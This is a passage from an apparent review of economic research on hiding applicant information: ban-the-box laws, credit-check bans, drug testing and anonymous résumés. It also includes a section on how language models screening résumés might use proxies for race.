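All of these calculations assume that applicants don't change their behavior. Patty and Penn (2023) drop that assumption in *Ban the Box?*. In their model, hiding a fact about applicants changes hiring directly, because employers can infer less, and indirectly, because it may change whether applicants find it worth investing in their skills. The two sets of choices must be consistent, because employers' decisions depend on how many applicants of each kind have invested, and applicants' investments depend on how employers will decide.

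The effect of hiding a fact depends on whether skill changes the decision. An employer might give a skills test but in practice hire nearly everyone without a record and almost nobody with one, so neither group gains anything by preparing. If the employer can no longer see records, it has to decide by the test, and both groups have a reason to prepare. The employer gets better workers, and people with records get a chance they did not have. People without records are worse off because they must now prepare for the test and may still fail it.

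*Ban the Box?* has a similar result, in which a ban helps the employer and hurts workers from the advantaged group. It also identifies cases where the employer and applicant agree about the policy. This is hard to reconcile with the usual view of ban-the-box laws, in which an employer gives up useful information for the applicant's sake.

Incentives can also weaken. If the pooled applicants look so unpromising that the employer stops testing anyone, even those who used to prepare have no reason to continue. The direction depends on the labour market, so no general conclusion about hiding information follows from the model. The model does imply that a matched-pair test will miss part of the effect of such a law, because fictitious applicants cannot respond to it by acquiring more or fewer skills.

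### Refitted and frozen models

The omitted-variable formula describes what happens when someone refits a score. But when a language model reads résumés, an employer's instructions do not change its weights, the numbers set during training.

Freezing the weights of an ordinary scoring formula prevents any substitution. Suppose an employer takes the first score, with its 10-point penalty for membership, and enters the same membership value for everyone without refitting. Members no longer score lower because of their membership, and the address keeps its weight of zero, so it doesn't become a proxy. This is in effect the second step of Pope and Sydnor's method, and it works for the same reason.

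Language models are less simple, because they can treat the same sentence differently in different contexts, even with frozen weights. A model that has learned from its training text which groups live where could estimate a missing group membership from the address. If it put the chance at 70% in N and 20% elsewhere, and applied the 10-point penalty in proportion, it would subtract 7 points in N and 2 elsewhere. Living in N would then lower a score by 5 points more than living elsewhere, as in the refitted score, without any change to the weights.

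The amount need not match, however. A model that overestimated the group's share of N as 90% would penalise the neighbourhood by 7 points, and one that applied only half of the penalty to people whose membership it had guessed would penalise it by 2.5. If a model penalised the neighbourhood by the same 5 points when the file stated membership, that would be the "no shift" case.

An instruction to ignore race leaves the label in the file, so the model doesn't have to guess it. A model that obeyed fully would stop penalizing the label and anything that stands in for it. The model would shift weight onto proxies only if it obeyed more narrowly, ignoring the word "Black" but still drawing the same conclusion from a college or a street. Some models may follow the instruction this way, but omitted-variable algebra cannot show that a particular model does.

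The formula applies again when a model is retrained. The closest match is an employer who deletes applicants' race from the firm's past hiring records, then fine-tunes a model on them, meaning trains it further. If the past decisions penalised race, training will reward the model for using whatever predicts race in the remaining text, just as regression does.

Alignment training is a looser match because it adjusts a model to earn good ratings for its answers, and those ratings may not track job performance or past hiring. Weight would move to proxies if the training discouraged explicit use of race while answers that happened to differ by race still earned better ratings. If such answers earned no better ratings, *c* would be zero and no weight would move.

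The two routes also require different tests. If the model infers the label from context, its weight on the college or the neighbourhood should rise when a researcher deletes the label from a file and asks the same question again. A shift that training has already produced may be present with or without the label, so the researcher needs a copy of the model from before the training to find it.

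## What employers did when criminal records were hidden

Ban-the-box laws stop employers from asking about criminal records on job applications. In 2015 such laws took effect for private employers in New Jersey and then in New York City, and Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications before and after. After employers removed the question, callbacks shifted towards white applicants. It is much less certain that such laws changed who has a job, because economists who have studied national surveys disagree about whether the laws affected employment.

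### The experiment in New Jersey and New York City

Agan and Starr applied for entry-level jobs at private companies, mostly chains of restaurants, food shops and other stores. Nearly all of these businesses screen applicants with online forms, so they have a box about criminal records to remove. In New Jersey, they sent the first wave of applications in the month before the law took effect on 1 March 2015, and the second in May and June. In New York City, where the law took effect on 27 October, the first wave ran from June to August and the second from the end of November to March 2016.

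In each wave, a store normally received two applications, one under a distinctively Black name and one under a distinctively white name. The names came from New Jersey birth certificates from around the applicants' supposed birth years. Among people whose first name and surname were both on the Black list, 97% were Black, and among those with both names on the white list, 92% were white. Because names can suggest class as well as race, Agan and Starr left out white names typical of children whose mothers had more education than the white median. The forms also gave employers more direct evidence of class, such as an address and a full work history.

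All the applicants were men of about 21 or 22. Random draws determined whether each had a felony conviction, whether he had a high school diploma or a GED (an equivalency certificate), and whether he had spent a year out of work between his two previous jobs. The convictions were for minor property or drug offences. A callback meant a voicemail or email within eight weeks asking the applicant to get in touch or come to an interview. The final sample had 14,640 applications to 4,292 stores, and 11.7% of the applications received a callback.

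Most of these employers had never asked about records. Only 37% of the applications in the first wave had the box, and under 4% in the second. Employers whose forms stayed the same served as a comparison group, so that Agan and Starr could subtract whatever else changed over those months, such as seasonal hiring. If *G* is the white callback rate minus the Black rate, among applicants who are otherwise identical, the estimated effect of the law is

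(change in *G* where the box disappeared) − (change in *G* where the form stayed the same)

Where employers removed the box, *G* rose from 0.8 to 4.0 percentage points. Elsewhere it fell by about half a point, so the estimated effect is 3.7 points, which is large when only about one application in ten gets a callback. Adjusting for the applicants' other characteristics and the mix of chains in each wave gave estimates between 3.6 and 4.1 points. The *p*-values were mostly near 0.04 but slightly above 0.05 in a few variants, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Neither place alone provides enough data to estimate it.

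The study's best-known figures differ slightly between versions. In the 2016 draft, white applicants to employers with the box received 7% more callbacks than identical Black applicants before the law and 45% more afterwards. The journal article, *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2018), gives 7% and 43%. The draft's figures come from the 11,118 applications to stores that received exactly one pair in each wave, where the gap in callback rates grew from 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points. For the published figures, *Examining Employer Race-based Discrimination Before and After Ban the Box*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, gives a gap of 0.8 points before the law and 4.4 points after it. The gaps after the law therefore differ by only 0.3 points between versions, and both versions imply a Black callback rate of a little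 over 10% in that period.

The 0.8-point gap before the law was not statistically significant. Saying the gap grew sixfold means dividing by that number, which is close to zero, so the rise of about 4 points is the safer figure.

The main weakness of the design is that Agan and Starr could not randomly assign which employers had the box. Their estimate is right only if, without the law, the gap between identical applicants would have changed by the same amount at both kinds of employer. Their data do not go back far enough to check earlier trends. They reply that chains usually use the same form nationwide, while local managers decide whom to call, and that the seasons ran in nearly opposite directions in the two places.

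The racial gap in callbacks was also larger without the box in a comparison that does not depend on timing. Before the laws, employers with the box called back 11.1% of white applicants and 10.9% of Black applicants, while employers without it called back 12.5% and 9.4%. Another difference between the two kinds of chain could explain these numbers, and a coincidence of timing could explain the change after the laws, but it is harder to think of one thing that would explain both.

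### What employers seemed to assume

The table below shows callback rates at the employers that removed the box. After the law took effect, these employers could not tell who had a record, so the table gives one rate for each race. The last column subtracts 1.3 points because callbacks rose by that much at employers whose forms did not change.

| | Before the law | After the law | Change, less the general rise |
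|---|---|---|---|
| **White, record** | 8.8% | 15.0% | +4.9 points |
| **White, no record** | 13.8% | 15.0% | −0.1 points |
| **Black, record** | 8.4% | 11.0% | +1.3 points |
| **Black, no record** | 12.7% | 11.0% | −3.0 points |

White men with records gained the most callbacks, and Black men without records lost callbacks. Simple prejudice against Black applicants could explain the gain but not the loss. An employer who never calls Black applicants and also avoids people with records would start calling white men with records once the box was gone, but would still call no Black men.

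If employers called back everyone at the average rate for his group, as in the earlier arithmetic of hidden records, the adjusted rates imply that they treated about 70% of the Black applicants and 2% of the white applicants as having a record. These estimates are rough, since without the 1.3-point adjustment the figure for Black applicants drops to 40% and the figure for white applicants becomes negative, which is impossible.

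Agan and Starr also conclude, by a different argument, that employers exaggerated the racial difference in criminal records. In the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which follows a sample of Americans born in the early 1980s, 29.4% of Black men and 24.7% of white men aged 18 to 25 without a degree had a criminal conviction. The difference is much wider in the whole population than among men with similar schooling, and employers could see applicants' schooling. Agan and Starr suggest that employers had a general impression that Black men are more often in trouble with the law, and did not consider whether this held among otherwise similar applicants.

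The comparison is loose because the convictions in that survey are self-reported and not limited to felonies, while most employers that have a box ask only about felonies. Employers may also care more about prison than about convictions. Doleac and Hansen cite surveys in which employers worried most about people who had recently been in prison. They also cite an estimate that a Black man born in 2001 had a 32% chance of ever serving time, against 6% for a white man. An employer trying to avoid former prisoners would therefore have more reason to use race than one trying to avoid people with convictions, but not enough to justify assumptions as far apart as 70% and 2%.

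The GED result supports Agan and Starr's reading more strongly. Among young men without college degrees, 43% of those with a GED had a conviction by age 25, compared with 18% of those with a diploma. A GED therefore predicts a criminal record much better than race does. Yet employers gave it almost no weight when they could see records, and hiding records did not significantly increase that weight. The penalty for a gap in employment did grow by about 2.5 points, as the theory predicts, but that estimate is too imprecise to be strong evidence.

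The economists' account therefore only partly fits what employers did. Employers relied more on race when they could not see criminal records, but they did not turn to the best predictor left on the form. If models behave similarly, an auditor who checks only the few fields that best predict the missing fact could miss a field the model had begun to rely on more.

### From callbacks to jobs

A callback gap between identical applicants does not measure the effect on total employment. Fictitious applicants never attend an interview, and employers may still reject a real applicant when they discover his record. Someone who doesn't get a callback from one employer may also find a job with another, and the first employer will probably hire somebody else.

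In the experiment, half of each racial group had a record. Outside it, Black men are more likely than white men to have one, so a larger share of them stands to gain when employers stop asking. Agan and Starr estimated the net effect by applying the changes in the table to the conviction rates in the youth survey. They estimated that average callbacks would fall by 1.7 points for Black men and rise by 1.1 points for white men, widening the gap between them by 2.8 points. They treated Black and white men as the only job seekers and assumed that other employers would respond like the ones in the experiment.

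In *The unintended consequences of “ban the box”*, Doleac and Hansen (2018) studied employment directly, using 2004 to 2014 data from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of American households. They compared changes in employment in places that adopted a ban-the-box law with changes over the same period in places without one. They focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree, because employers who want to avoid people with recent convictions have most reason to suspect this group.

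After a law took effect, young Black men without a degree were 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job, a 5.1% fall. The fall for Hispanic men was 2.3 points, or 2.9%, and was only marginally significant. The effects were larger among men who had neither a high school diploma nor a GED.

Several details fit the idea that employers were guessing which applicants had records. The fall was smaller where Black men made up more of the population, presumably because employers there could not easily avoid hiring them. It was larger when national unemployment was high, so employers had more applicants to choose from. Older Black men without degrees became more likely to have a job. Doleac and Hansen take this as evidence against simple dislike of Black workers, since employers who felt that way would not replace young Black men with older ones.

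The size of the main effect is harder to accept, because few of the laws in those years applied to private employers. Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, calculated that in 2013 a third of men aged 25 to 34 without a four-year degree lived somewhere with a ban, but only 3% lived somewhere with a ban that applied to private employers. State and local government employed about 5% of young men in the sample. A fall of 3.4 points would equal about two-thirds of those jobs, so most of the effect would have to come from private employers that the law did not cover. Kaestner and Wang also found essentially no fall in young Black men's public-sector employment over the same period.

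### Two surveys with different answers

Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, found mistakes in how Doleac and Hansen had coded the laws. Correcting them barely changed the estimates from the Current Population Survey. But in the American Community Survey, a much larger government survey, the corrected data showed no statistically significant effect on employment. After the corrections, the two surveys' results differed by a statistically significant amount, which they had not in the published estimates.

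Small sample size does not explain the larger survey's null result well, because that survey had more power to detect an effect of the size the smaller one showed. Burton and Wasser found no evidence that survey weights or who was sampled explained the disagreement, and only limited evidence that the surveys' different frequencies did. Starr had found a similar disagreement in preliminary work in 2015. The Current Population Survey showed a growing racial disparity in local government employment after public-sector bans, while the American Community Survey showed no significant change.

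Doleac and Hansen had already given a reason to distrust the larger survey. It changed its employment questions in 2008, and its documentation warns users not to compare answers from before and after the change. When they used only the years from 2008 onwards, they found a significant fall in young Black men's employment in that survey too. This is a reasonable defence, but they made the estimate before Burton and Wasser corrected the coding of the laws. It would be more convincing if the fall also appeared with the corrected coding.

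Kaestner and Wang also used the Current Population Survey but extended the period to 2019. By then, 26% of young men without a degree lived under a ban that applied to private employers. They separated the laws by which employers they covered. The table gives their estimates for Black men aged 25 to 34 without a four-year degree, in percentage points of employment, with standard errors in parentheses. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error is usually not statistically significant.

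| | 2004–2014 | 2014–2019 | 2004–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any ban** | −3.4 (1.9) | +2.5 (2.0) | −2.1 (1.3) |
| **Private employers** | +2.5 (2.5) | −2.8 (3.4) | −1.2 (1.8) |
| **State government only** | −10.2 (2.5) | +0.3 (2.7) | −4.9 (1.7) |
| **Local government only** | −1.1 (2.0) | +3.8 (2.3) | −0.9 (1.3) |
| **State and local government** | −2.6 (3.0) | +5.8 (2.7) | −1.2 (1.5) |

Kaestner and Wang reproduced Doleac and Hansen's figure for the earlier period, though only at marginal significance. Employment rose after 2014, and they found no significant effect over the whole period. One explanation is that unemployment was lower in the later years, so employers needed workers too much to turn away whole groups. That would agree with Doleac and Hansen's finding about unemployment.

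Kaestner and Wang think the earlier fall was more likely spurious. Most of it came from laws that covered only state employees. These laws appeared to lower young Black men's employment by 10 percentage points, although only about 2% of the sample worked for a state. The apparent effect was also close to zero where state jobs were most common and about 12 points where they were rare, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the laws had caused it.

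To check their method, Kaestner and Wang ran the same analysis on disability, which ban-the-box laws should hardly affect. Ten of the 45 estimates (22%) were statistically significant, when chance alone should produce about 5%. The estimates are not independent, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that this kind of analysis produces significant results too often, which is another reason for caution. Doleac and Hansen used much the same design and data.

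These arguments weaken the evidence that employment fell, but they don't rule out a fall. Kaestner and Wang's estimate for the whole period is compatible with anything from a fall of about 4.6 points to a rise of about 0.4, a range that includes the 3.4-point fall that Doleac and Hansen estimated. For laws that apply to private employers, which are the most similar to those in Agan and Starr's experiment, the range in the later period runs from a fall of about 9 points to a rise of about 4. Kaestner and Wang acknowledge that they cannot reliably detect small effects with their data, partly because many men in the sample have no criminal record and partly because it is often unclear which law applied to whom.

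They suggest that the laws may do little because they are hard to enforce. An employer can secretly run a background check before the law allows it. A study they cite found that 21% of businesses around Minneapolis and St Paul still had the question about criminal records on their forms in 2016. Many employers also say they are willing to hire people with records, which would leave them less reason to guess who has one. Weak enforcement explains less about the chains in Agan and Starr's experiment, because nearly all of them removed the question when the law required it.

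### People with records and high-crime neighbourhoods

The national surveys have no data on criminal records, so they group the people the laws should help with those the laws might hurt. Other researchers have followed people known to have records. If the laws do hide records from employers, these people should do better, at least until the background check.

The results vary. In their review, Kaestner and Wang describe a study by Jackson and Zhao of a Massachusetts law that covered all employers. After the law, employment among people with an arrest record fell by two to three percentage points, or 4% to 6%. Kaestner and Wang doubt the result because employment trends for people with and without records seem to have differed before the law changed. Rose studied a similar law in Seattle and found no meaningful effect on people who had been in prison or under the supervision of the state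 corrections department. Kaestner and Wang object that Rose had only one city with a ban and a few places to compare it with, which makes the uncertainty hard to measure.

Craigie's national study is more favourable to the laws. She used the same youth survey as Agan and Starr, for years up to 2015, and found that bans raised the chance that a young adult with a conviction held a public-sector job by four percentage points, or about 60%. Other employment did not fall. CCRC, a group that follows the legal consequences of criminal records, reports in *New national study finds ban-the-box policies generally effective* that Craigie found no evidence that the bans led public employers to rely on racial stereotypes. She told the group that the evidence was mixed once private employers were included. Her finding on public employers is a problem for Doleac and Hansen, because nearly all the laws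 they studied applied to those employers.

Differences between the laws may explain some of the disagreement. Weiss, Dawson and colleagues, in *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, distinguish rules about when an employer may ask about a record from rules about what the employer may do with the answer. Under the second kind, an employer can withdraw a job offer only if the record is sufficiently related to the work. This protects people with records at the final stage, but it could make substitution worse at the first stage, because an employer who wants to avoid them can no longer count on rejecting them later.

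Shoag and Veuger compared neighbourhoods with high and low rates of violent crime, assuming that more people in the high-crime ones have records. After a ban, employment rose by about 3.5% in high-crime neighbourhoods relative to low-crime ones. Using the American Community Survey, they also found that Black men's employment increased.

Doleac and Hansen object that the low-crime areas are a poor comparison group because the laws affect people there too. If employers begin to avoid Black applicants in general, people without records lose jobs, and the difference between the two kinds of neighbourhood shrinks even if nobody in the high-crime areas gains. They add in their 2018 version that the population of these neighbourhoods may have changed since 2000, the year of the crime figures. Kaestner and Wang object that even in high-crime areas only a small fraction of residents have records,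 so a 3.5% rise in employment for the whole area seems too large.

Studies of what happened when employers gained easier access to records also disagree. Agan and Starr cite work by Bushway linking online databases of criminal records to smaller racial gaps in employment. Finlay, however, found that the databases helped young Black men without records but seemed to lower employment among young Black men as a whole. If hiding records reverses both effects, it would hurt young Black men without records but raise employment among young Black men overall. The first effect is consistent with the callback results for Black men without records, but the second conflicts with Doleac and Hansen's claim that the group as a whole lost jobs.

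The callback experiment's results hold however this dispute is resolved. Removing the box could lead local managers to pass over more Black applicants and still hardly change Black men's total employment, either because other employers never had a box or because Black men with records gain some of the jobs that those without records lose. There is strong evidence that employers put more weight on race in the jobs and places the experiment covered, but nobody has yet shown that this reduced Black men's employment overall. Callbacks are the closer comparison for a model that screens applications, since the model is also used to choose who reaches the next stage before anyone has met the applicant.

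## Credit-check bans, added tests and anonymous applications

Bans on using credit reports in hiring took effect in ten American states between 2007 and 2013. Like a criminal record, bad credit is an individual signal that is more common among Black applicants, so these bans offer a second test of whether employers who lose such a signal rely more on race or its correlates. After the bans, people with money troubles found work faster, but Black job-seekers probably found it more slowly, though the evidence for the latter is less settled. Some employers have instead added information through drug tests or job tests, and a few in Europe have tried removing names from applications.

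### People in financial distress

Friedberg, Hynes and Pattison (2021), in *Who Benefits from Bans on Employer Credit Checks?*, used a government survey that followed about 42,000 households from 2008 to 2013 and recorded week by week whether people had work. The survey has no credit reports, so they counted people as financially distressed if their household had failed to meet all its essential expenses at some point in the past year. This is a reasonable substitute, because in another survey 57% of people who found it very difficult to pay their bills reported a subprime credit score, compared with 19% of everyone else.

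They compared how quickly unemployed people found jobs before and after each ban, using states without bans to account for other changes. The weekly chance of finding a job rose by about 28% for distressed job-seekers, with a standard error of nearly 10 points. Before the bans, 21.5% of distressed job-seekers in these states found work within three months, against 27.2% of other job-seekers, so a gain of that size would close the gap.

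Two checks support the result. Most of the laws exempt some jobs, such as those in finance and management, and financially distressed people whose last job was exempt gained nothing. Friedberg and colleagues also assigned imaginary bans to randomly chosen states 1,000 times, and the real bans produced a stronger result than 96.7% of the imaginary ones. People without money troubles whose last job was exempt also found work faster, which is harder to explain because the bans should not have affected them directly. Friedberg and colleagues suggest that distressed applicants had stopped competing for those jobs. The estimate halved and lost statistical significance when the researchers defined exempt jobs more broadly.

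Among all job-seekers without money troubles, the chance of finding work rose by 3.8%, with a standard error of 8.6 points. That is too imprecise to rule out a loss large enough to cancel the distressed group's whole gain. There were about two and a half times as many of these job-seekers as distressed ones, so a fall of roughly 10% in their job-finding would be enough. When Friedberg and colleagues looked only at those most like the distressed group in age, education, race and past wages, the estimate was about −8%, but it was even less precise.

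Distressed people hired under a ban were also about 13 percentage points less likely to lose the job involuntarily within a year than distressed people hired without one. If credit reports had been helping employers avoid unreliable workers, a ban should have made such job losses more likely. Employers may therefore have been giving weight to reports that predicted little, although the reports might still predict rare events, such as theft, that the survey would miss.

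Hiding one item from a credit report has had less effect than hiding the whole report. American credit bureaus delete a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, and *Bad Credit, No Problem?* finds that the deletion had no effect on employment or earnings. Most people whose bankruptcy was deleted still have late payments or debts in collection on file, so an employer who reads the report has other reasons to turn them down.

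### What employers asked for instead

In *No More Credit Score*, Ballance, Clifford and Shoag studied neighbourhoods instead of individuals. They used credit-bureau data to identify census tracts (areas with roughly 1,800 employed residents each) where the average credit score had fallen below 620. They compared the change in employment in these tracts with the change in other tracts in the same state and in low-score tracts in states without a ban.

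After a ban, employment in low-score tracts rose by 6.6% relative to these comparisons, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Allowing for existing trends in each state's low-score tracts reduced the estimate to 4.1%. The largest gains were in government jobs, while employment in finance, which nearly all the laws exempt, did not change significantly. The result is less certain than its standard error implies, because when Ballance and colleagues assigned imaginary bans to states that had none, 6% to 8% of the imaginary bans gave a larger estimate than the real ones.

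Ballance and colleagues also used commuting to rule out a general recovery in low-score neighbourhoods as the explanation. Some people in Massachusetts, which has no ban, work across the border in Connecticut, which has one. If the ban matters, residents of low-score tracts in Massachusetts should become more likely to commute to Connecticut, even when total employment in their own tract stays the same. Among residents of low-score tracts in states without a ban, employment in states with one rose by between 4.5% and 7.6%, depending on how they measured poor credit.

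These gains seem to have come from other neighbourhoods, since employment fell in tracts with average scores between 630 and 650 and total employment did not change. The working paper's summary says the bans "increased" employment in the lowest-scoring tracts, but the summary of the published article, *No more credit score* (2020), uses "shifted", which fits the evidence better.

Ballance and colleagues examined about 74 million online job advertisements to find out what employers used in place of credit reports. In cities with low average credit scores, a ban raised the share of advertisements requiring a college degree by about 5 percentage points (standard error 1.8). The average share across all cities was only 20%. Employers in the low-score cities also asked for about three more months of experience. In the ban-the-box experiment, by contrast, employers relied more on race but gave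 almost no weight to applicants' school qualifications.

A degree is a legitimate qualification, but it is correlated with race, so asking for it more often counts as substitution. Ballance and colleagues found that tracts with more Black residents have fewer college graduates per person with a fair or better credit score. An employer who replaces credit checks with degree requirements may therefore exclude more Black applicants than before, without considering anyone's race.

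In a separate national survey, Ballance and colleagues found that Black people in the labour force became 1.1 percentage points less likely to have a job after a ban, relative to other people in the same state, with a standard error of 0.3. The advertisements offer a plausible explanation but do not prove it, because the researchers could not observe whom the advertisers rejected. Oddly, credit checks in their data also fell by only 7% to 11% after a ban. They attribute this to exempt industries and to noisy data from a single credit bureau, but if employers did keep checking, the bans are a less likely cause of such large changes in employment.

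### Black job-seekers

Bartik and Nelson (2025), in *Deleting a Signal*, estimate that credit-check bans lowered the job-finding rate of Black job-seekers by 3 percentage points. They also find that Black people hired under a ban were 4 percentage points more likely to lose the job involuntarily. The estimates have varied between versions. The abstract of an early draft, reproduced in Public Citizen's *The racial effects of pre-employment credit screening*, gives a proportional fall in job-finding of roughly 7% to 15%. According to that abstract, they used the Current Population Survey and state unemployment insurance records to compare workers covered by a ban with those who were not, across states, periods and types of job.

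They argue that hiding a signal hurts the group for which it was most accurate compared with the alternatives, even if employers don't use race to guess who has bad credit. Employers can also judge applicants by other means, such as interviews, but the random error in those judgements has a standard deviation about 60% higher for Black job-seekers than for white ones.

Suppose, for example, that Black and white applicants are equally able, and an employer hires anyone whose estimated ability is at least one standard deviation above average. A credit report measures everyone's ability with an error as large as the spread of ability. An interview is equally accurate for white applicants, but its error is 60% larger for Black applicants. An employer who weights both sources by their accuracy hires 11.0% of white applicants and 9.5% of Black applicants. Without credit reports, the figures are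 7.9% and 3.0%.

Both groups lose because the employer can confidently identify fewer exceptional applicants. Black applicants lose more because the employer must rely on the interview alone, which tells it less about them. An employer with the same number of jobs to fill would lower its standard, but Black applicants would remain behind unless the standard fell to the average or below. An auditor who saw only the wider gap might blame proxies for race, although this employer used none. Something similar could happen if someone redacts a college from a résumé because it reveals race, and the model is worse at judging one racial group's other qualifications.

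The harm should also depend on what other information employers have about applicants. *The Unintended Consequences of Employer Credit Check Bans for Labor Markets* (2022) found that vacancies fell after the bans, but less in occupations where other signals of ability were commonly available. They fell most for routine work.

### Why the studies can disagree about who gains

The studies of credit-check bans divide people in different ways and compare them with different groups.

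| | People studied | Compared with | Estimated effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Friedberg and colleagues** | Job-seekers in financial distress | Distressed job-seekers in states without a ban | 28% higher chance of finding work each week |
| **Ballance and colleagues, neighbourhoods** | Residents of low-score tracts | Other tracts in the state, and low-score tracts elsewhere | 6.6% more employment |
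| **Ballance and colleagues, individuals** | Black people in the labour force | Other people in the same state | 1.1 points less employment |
| **Bartik and Nelson** | Black job-seekers | Workers whom no ban covered | 3 points lower job-finding rate |

A ban on credit checks can help people with bad credit but hurt Black people overall, because most people with bad credit are not Black and many Black people have good credit. In Friedberg and colleagues' data, Black people accounted for 17% of periods of unemployment among financially distressed people and 12% among everyone else. The losses could fall on Black applicants who would have passed a credit check, just as Black men without criminal records lost callbacks when employers stopped asking about records on applications.

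However, the two estimates are hard to reconcile. In that survey, Black job-seekers had money troubles during about 36% of their periods of unemployment. Friedberg and colleagues cite a 2019 version of Bartik and Nelson's paper in which Black job-seekers' chance of finding work fell by 14%. If that chance rose by 28% for distressed Black job-seekers, as it did for distressed job-seekers overall, it would have had to fall by more than a third for other Black job-seekers to produce the 14% average fall. It seems more likely that distressed Black job-seekers gained less than other distressed people, or that one of the two estimates is too large.

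Friedberg and colleagues could not settle this with their own data. Their estimate for Black job-seekers was a gain of about 3%, with a standard error of 45 points, and it changed considerably when they left out California. Their data included only about 200 periods of unemployment among Black people in states with bans.

Part of the difference comes from how the surveys work. The Current Population Survey interviews people monthly and does not follow those who move, so it misses many short periods of unemployment. When Friedberg and colleagues dropped short periods and movers from their own data, their estimate for Black job-seekers changed from a small gain to a fall of about 13%, close to Bartik and Nelson's. This helps reconcile the studies but does not show which sample gives the better answer, since people who find work within weeks or move for a job also matter.

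The evidence that Black workers lost ground is nevertheless more consistent for credit-check bans than for ban-the-box laws. Bartik and Nelson found a loss under credit-check bans in the Current Population Survey, and Ballance and colleagues found one in the American Community Survey. For ban-the-box laws, results from the two surveys conflict.

### When employers gain information

If hiding a signal makes employers rely more on race, giving them a new signal should make them rely on race less. Drug testing spread quickly enough in the United States to allow a check of this prediction. Among workplaces with at least 50 employees, the share that tested for drugs rose from 16% in 1988 to 48% in 1993. From the late 1980s, some states encouraged testing, for example with cheaper insurance for employers who tested, while others restricted it.

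*Discrimination and the Effects of Drug Testing on Black Employment* (Wozniak, 2014) compared 14 states that encouraged drug testing with seven that restricted it and with the rest, which did neither. Laws that encouraged testing raised the share of low-skilled Black men working in industries where testing is common by 7% to 10%, compared with all states without such a law. The rise was as much as 30% compared with states that restricted testing, but that figure reflects the difference between two opposite policies. These men's wages also rose, because more of them worked for large firms and in better-paid industries. In states that restricted testing, employers seem to have hired white women in place of Black workers.

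Employers had no good reason to treat race as a sign of drug use. In a national survey covering 1990 to 2006, 13% of white people and 12% of Black people reported using drugs in the past month. The figures are self-reported, but Wozniak found no strong evidence that one group under-reports more than the other. She cites research showing that Americans nevertheless associate drug use with Black people. A test would then help Black applicants who don't use drugs by correcting a false belief. Wozniak cannot rule out another explanation, that tests gave employers more new information about Black applicants than about white ones.

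She also could not see which employers tested. A special tabulation of survey answers suggested that testing grew in Louisiana after the state encouraged it, but gave mixed results on whether restrictive laws reduced testing. The 30% figure comes entirely from a comparison with the restrictive states, so it is harder to interpret than the 7% to 10% figure, whose comparison group is mostly neutral states.

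*Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (Autor and Scarborough, 2008) found that a job test had no measurable effect on the share of minority hires at a national retail chain, even though minority applicants scored lower on it. The paper compared hiring before and after the chain's 1,363 stores switched from informal screening to the test, which they all did within about a year. After the switch, the typical new employee stayed at least 10% longer, and productivity rose by similar amounts among minority and other hires.

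Autor and Scarborough think the most plausible explanation is that neither the managers nor the test was biased. If managers' informal judgements already reflected the average group difference that the test measured, the scores gave them no new reason to think worse of minority applicants as a group, but still helped them choose better individuals within each group. On this account, drug testing raised Black employment because employers had been too pessimistic about Black applicants, while the retail test did not change minority hiring because managers had not underestimated minority applicants to begin with.

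Criminal background checks appear to work more like drug tests. In *Perceived Criminality, Criminal Background Checks, and the Racial Hiring Practices of Employers* (2006), Holzer, Raphael and Stoll found that employers who check criminal records are more likely to hire Black workers. The difference was greater among employers who said they were reluctant to hire people with records, which would make sense if employers who don't check use race to guess who has a record. This evidence is weaker than a before-and-after comparison because employers choose whether to check, and those who do may differ in other ways, such as having a personnel department that also watches for discrimination.

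### Taking the name off the application

Credit-check bans and background checks leave race visible. Anonymous applications hide the sensitive attribute itself, as redaction does.

France's public employment service ran the best-known trial of anonymous applications in 2010 and 2011. Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015) evaluated it in *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*. The service invited about 1,000 firms that were hiring, and roughly six in ten agreed to take part. It then randomly assigned these firms to receive either ordinary résumés or résumés without the name, address and other personal details at the top. The minority candidates in the study were immigrants, children of immigrants and people living in deprived neighbourhoods.

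Anonymity hurt the minority candidates. With ordinary résumés, about one in ten of them got an interview, compared with one in eight of the other candidates. With anonymous résumés, about one in 22 did, compared with one in six. The gap grew from 2 or 3 percentage points to about 12.

Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon give two connected reasons. First, firms chose whether to take part, and those that agreed had been treating minority candidates more favourably than those that refused. Second, recruiters at these firms appear to have given less weight to an employment gap or a thin work history when they could see that the candidate came from a disadvantaged background, which they could no longer do once the background was hidden.

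With ordinary résumés, the firms interviewed minority candidates slightly less often than other candidates overall, but more often than they would have interviewed other candidates with otherwise similar résumés. An auditor who looked only at the overall interview rates would have seen a small disadvantage and might have expected anonymity to remove it.

The wider gap does not show substitution either. It could have widened because recruiters stopped making an allowance for minority candidates once they could not tell who they were. As with military service and gaps in employment, the hidden attribute had changed the meaning of another fact. To show substitution, the trial would have needed evidence that recruiters gave more weight to clues about origin, such as a foreign language or a school in a poor suburb, when the name was missing.

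Anonymous applications had better results in Sweden. *Do Anonymous Job Application Procedures Level the Playing Field?* (Åslund and Nordström Skans, 2012) compared hiring in parts of Gothenburg's city administration that used anonymous applications between 2004 and 2006 with hiring in parts that kept the usual procedure. Anonymity improved the chances of an interview for both women and people of non-Western origin. Women also received more job offers, but people of non-Western origin did not. One possible reason is that the interview revealed what the form had hidden, so recruiters' preferences could again affect their decisions. The city did not choose the participating offices at random, so the study is weaker evidence of cause than the French trial.

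In a German pilot, eight employers, including large companies and public bodies, tried anonymous applications for a year from late 2010. According to Krause, Rinne and Zimmermann (2012), in *Anonymous Job Applications in Europe*, anonymity could help a group that an employer had been putting at a disadvantage. It made little difference where there had been no such disadvantage, and it could hinder employers that had been trying to recruit more people from a group.

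*Anonymous Job Applications of Fresh Ph.D. Economists* (2012), by the same three economists, reports a small randomised experiment at a European research institute that was recruiting economists with new doctorates. Women were more likely than men to get an interview with ordinary applications, but the difference disappeared when applications were anonymous. Ballance and colleagues cite an opposite case, Goldin and Rouse's finding that blind auditions, which hide musicians' gender, raised the employment of women, presumably because the people choosing had preferred men.

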